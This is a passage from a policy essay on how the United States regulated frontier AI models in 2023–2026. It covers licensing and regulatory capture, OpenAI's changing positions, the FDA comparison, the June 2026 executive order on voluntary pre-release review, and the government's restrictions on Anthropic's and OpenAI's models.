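Supporters of an agency reply that leading companies also benefit from having no regulator. In 2023, the FTC's chair warned that large technology companies could use their data and computing resources to crush rivals. Chilson criticised this warning in his testimony as excessive scepticism. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that companies' voluntary safety policies were already setting the agenda for regulation. Without a public body, the companies with the most prominent policies can define what counts as responsible conduct. But they cannot make it a crime to compete with them, so Chilson's objection to licensing is stronger than his objection to regulation in general.

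The other common reply is that good design can limit capture. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research and wider access for civil-society groups, including before anyone drafts a law. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough. Khan suggests that government staff could test the models themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers. The government would then not have to rely on private assessors paid by the companies they assess. This proposal is more useful than a general promise of independence. If the government also paid for the tests, it would remove part of the compliance cost that falls hardest on small companies.

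### OpenAI's changes of position

If licensing protects the leading companies, one might expect them to keep asking for it. Altman asked for it in May 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said something similar, according to Brookings. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* allows that the company may have objected mainly to regulation by a state rather than the federal government. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star-Spangled AI* described a wider pattern of frontier developers backing away from their earlier support for regulation.

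When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, a senator asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the European Union's. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous", according to Coconote's transcript. The question was loaded, and Altman did accept "some guardrails" and a risk-based approach, according to the U.S. Senate record. But when a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, the other three witnesses, including Smith, said yes, while Altman said it could be helpful but was not needed. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that all four witnesses had urged a hands-off approach.

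OpenAI had a bigger business to protect in 2025 than in 2023, yet it turned against prior approval. This counts against the simplest version of the capture story, in which a leading company wants licences to shut out its rivals. One possible reason for the change is that approval can delay the leader's own products, which may hurt it more than weaker competition helps. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. That is plausible, but it would explain almost any position OpenAI took, so it is poor evidence for a theory about licensing in particular. Chilson's claim was also about the effects of licensing, and a licensing regime could still entrench OpenAI even if the company no longer wanted one.

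OpenAI changed its position again in June 2026 with *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo testing by CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Large frontier developers would also need annual independent audits, and the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. These requirements go much further than what Altman supported in 2025, but they do not include the power to refuse permission that he proposed in 2023.

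The blueprint tries to answer the capture objection by focusing on the most capable systems, and it promises to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan thinks OpenAI asserts this protection without building it into the proposal. She compares the audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier. How much they would burden start-ups depends on where Congress puts the threshold and who pays, and the blueprint settles neither. She also worries that CAISI would design its tests with the developers, who could then influence what counts as dangerous even if the law treated every company alike.

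OpenAI has also started to use the argument about small companies. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources from safety, especially at start-ups. He may be right, since fifty sets of rules would be a heavy burden for a small developer. But a single federal law would also suit OpenAI, which was already in talks with the administration about how to test models. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic still faced criticism that the regulation they supported could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

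The same criticism could apply to the frontier-model safety law that Chilson and Thierer themselves requested in June 2026. Even without requiring licences, the law could favour the leading developers if they helped write its standards and smaller companies struggled to pay for the tests.

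## Pre-approval and voluntary review of frontier models in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the White House began to consider pre-approval because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company at first offered only to selected users. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) described growing concern that Mythos and some other powerful models could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software without human help.

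On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order to deal with AI models that create security vulnerabilities. He wanted these models to reach the public only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, this is pre-approval, but for a much smaller group than all AI models.

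### The cost-of-delay argument

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* appeared on Chilson's newsletter in response. Chilson presumably wrote it with Adam Thierer, his co-author on the 2023 R Street essay, because it refers to that essay as something "we wrote". They called FDA-style regulation a shocking reversal for an administration that had promised to treat AI as an opportunity, and welcomed a statement by the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that seemed to back away from Hassett's remark.

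Their main argument is that the public blames officials more for harmful approvals than for harmful delays. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, everyone blames the FDA, but if it holds back a drug that would have saved people, hardly anyone notices, because those who die never learn that the treatment existed. Officials therefore have a reason to ask for more evidence even when the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

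Chilson and Thierer's leading example is propranolol, a beta blocker. By their account, the FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite expert estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. They also mention the slow approval of COVID tests and the 1988 AIDS protest, when more than 1,000 patients and activists gathered outside the FDA to demand experimental treatments.

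Officials do face uneven blame, but the examples all show caution doing harm. Caution also prevented harm in the early 1960s, when the FDA held up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries where doctors were already using it. AI developers have the opposite bias from officials, because a company earns revenue from an early release while most of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on other people. Taking the decision away from an overly cautious official could therefore leave it with an executive who takes too much risk.

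Chilson and Thierer contrast the 10–15 years that a typical drug takes to develop with the 10–15 months after which many AI models are obsolete. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and clinical trials before the FDA has an application to review. It would be fairer to compare the length of a review with the life of the product. Delay still matters on that measure, since a 90-day review would use up 20% to 30% of a model's life, and a 30-day review 7% to 10%.

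Chilson and Thierer also object on legal grounds. They argue that AI models generate speech, so an approval process like the one for new drugs looks a lot like an unconstitutional prior restraint. A prior restraint stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards, and American courts rarely allow one. The argument is strongest against a review of what a model says, for example if officials held back a chatbot because of its answers about politics. It is weaker against a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, because breaking in is closer to conduct than to speech. A voluntary review might never reach a court, because a company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge.

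Chilson and Thierer do accept a role for government. They support voluntary testing and early access for cyber defenders, and they want government to help develop standards, share information and respond quickly to concrete threats.

### Where the drug comparison fits

Drug approval depends on specific claims that a trial can test, such as that a pill lowers blood pressure. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make testable claims. It adds that a system may work in controlled conditions and fail in the real world. Both points support Chilson and Thierer, who ask what "safe" would mean for a tool with an unlimited number of uses. They matter less for the narrower question that worried the White House, whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, because testers can check this by giving the model software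 to attack.

Other parts of the FDA model are easier to apply to AI. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that FDA-style documentation requirements alone would be a large improvement. The government could require these documents without having the power to block a release. The institute also warned that a regulator's funding can leave it beholden to industry. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the FDA, because drug companies' fees pay for much of its review work.

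Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how its costs compare with the harm it prevents. The inequality below is only an illustration, and it comes from neither Chilson nor his critics. A review pays when

(chance of serious harm) × (chance that review prevents it) × (size of the harm) > (monthly benefit of the model × months of delay) + compliance cost.

Suppose a serious attack would cost $500 billion and a review has a 20% chance of preventing it. Suppose also that each month of delay costs $2 billion and compliance costs $20 million. A one-month review would be worthwhile if the chance of an attack were above about 2%, and a three-month review if it were above about 6%. If the review had a 50% chance of preventing the attack, the one-month threshold would fall to about 0.8%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the threshold depends as much on the quality of the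 review as on its length.

In their article, Chilson and Thierer give good reasons to think that the benefits of a new model are large, that delays could be long and that compliance costs would weigh most on small developers. They are right that any safety evaluation should count the benefits it delays, but a fair account would also count the attacks it prevents, which they don't estimate. Each month of delay also loses less benefit than their drug examples suggest. A patient waiting for propranolol might have had no good alternative, whereas someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the previous one, and so loses only the improvement.

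The left-hand side is harder to estimate, but people can try. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. This could give rough estimates of the chance and size of a disaster. It would not show how often a review would prevent one, which depends on what testers can find in the time they have and what the developer does about their findings.

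### The executive order of 2 June

The order that Hassett had mentioned nearly failed. A leaked draft would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was to start. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry worried a voluntary review could become licensing and help China catch up.

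Trump signed a revised version on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for using it. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the NSA director would both set the standard and decide which models met it, and that the order gave no public definition of the term.

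The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, which may come well before the public launch. The order sets no limit on the time between the two releases.

The order also provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Sacks overstated this when he said the order expressly forbade a new licensing regime. Agencies cannot cite that section as their authority to require a licence, but the order's general provisions preserve the powers they have under other laws.

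Chilson approved of the order's disclaimer, which had also been in the leaked draft, and thought the cut to 30 days gave companies more certainty. But he noted that the government had no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered, or for giving its views on which trusted partners could receive a model once the 30 days were over. He warned that officials could use these gaps to pick winners and losers, or to put short-term security worries ahead of longer-term security, economic growth and innovation. He also said the existing informal approach might already be arbitrary and unpredictable, so the order might be an improvement. He wanted close scrutiny of the order, especially from Congress, which he considers ultimately responsible for writing the rules on AI.

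His point about deadlines is strong. A 30-day limit does little for a developer that must wait two months to learn whether its model is covered. Sacks claimed that the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. If so, the delay term in the inequality would fall to zero and even a weak review might be worthwhile, but that depends on the government answering promptly.

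Chilson had also questioned whether the government could test models fast enough. Frazier and Rozenshtein credit him with pointing out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and they were unsure whether CAISI had the resources to review that many. At that pace, testers could have had all six under review at once if each review took 90 days, or about two at a time if each took 30. Sacks said the order was meant only for big jumps in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not for routine updates. That limit would reduce the workload further, but it is not in the published text.

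Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, was more critical. He called the order a mistake, though not a huge one, because it set up infrastructure for a licensing regime. He objected above all to the secrecy. Most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. He also asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Ball did not oppose early government access itself, since he and Frazier had earlier proposed a period for officials to "kick the tires" of new models.

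The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the order amounted to de facto licensing, because no leading developer could safely refuse the president. He noted that the government had already vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to give more organisations access to Mythos. He still preferred the order to nothing, and wanted Congress to turn it into law. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* considered it less strict, and took it as a sign that supporters of rapid AI development still had the upper hand in the administration.

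A week before the signing, when the order seemed to have been abandoned, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued for an orderly process. They conceded that a 90-day wait was a real drawback and that a voluntary programme could become the template for a mandatory one. But they argued that without the order, the government would still get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under great pressure would improvise and probably overreach.

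### The restrictions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The government intervened on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, without waiting for an attack. A directive barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable, which Anthropic had released for general use, had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had acted under national security export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

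The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, a voluntary review had already taken place, and it did not prevent a much more disruptive intervention.

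The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed and that Fable would return worldwide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the company promised to let federal authorities check its frontier models for weaknesses before release. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. Bove added, citing Politico, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, as seems likely, other developers had good reason to doubt that they could refuse a similar request.

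In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026), which carried a CNN report. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model on a par with Mythos. In a memo to staff, Sam Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company said it hoped to release the model widely within weeks.

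The two cases support Ball and Mowshowitz's view that a developer could need the government's permission in practice even when no law required it. They are weaker evidence that the June order created this power, because the framework was not ready, the Anthropic directive relied on export controls, and the OpenAI request came from the White House, which left companies unsure who was in charge. These facts fit Chilson's description of the informal approach as arbitrary and unpredictable, and Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about terms set case by case.

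The Anthropic case is also awkward for Chilson and Thierer. They condemned the directive as arbitrary, but their article on the FDA had endorsed rapid government responses to concrete threats, and the administration could say it was responding to one. The frontier-model law they wanted from Congress would have required officials to explain the threat and might have let Anthropic contest their explanation.

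### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In August it showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that the secrecy helped the biggest companies, a version of the capture argument that Chilson has made since 2023.

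The test questions need to be secret so that developers can't train their models to pass, but that does not justify hiding the procedure. In June, Mowshowitz had likewise accepted confidential tests but not a confidential structure or results. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who supported the order, noted that AI companies already publish results on cyber and biological risks without revealing the questions.

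The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. Conner also asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework appears not to have been made public since. It may contain the deadlines that Chilson found missing from the June order, but a developer outside the selected group cannot find out. Chilson's fullest response to the year's interventions is still the June post with Thierer, which they wrote before the GPT-5.6 request and the framework existed.
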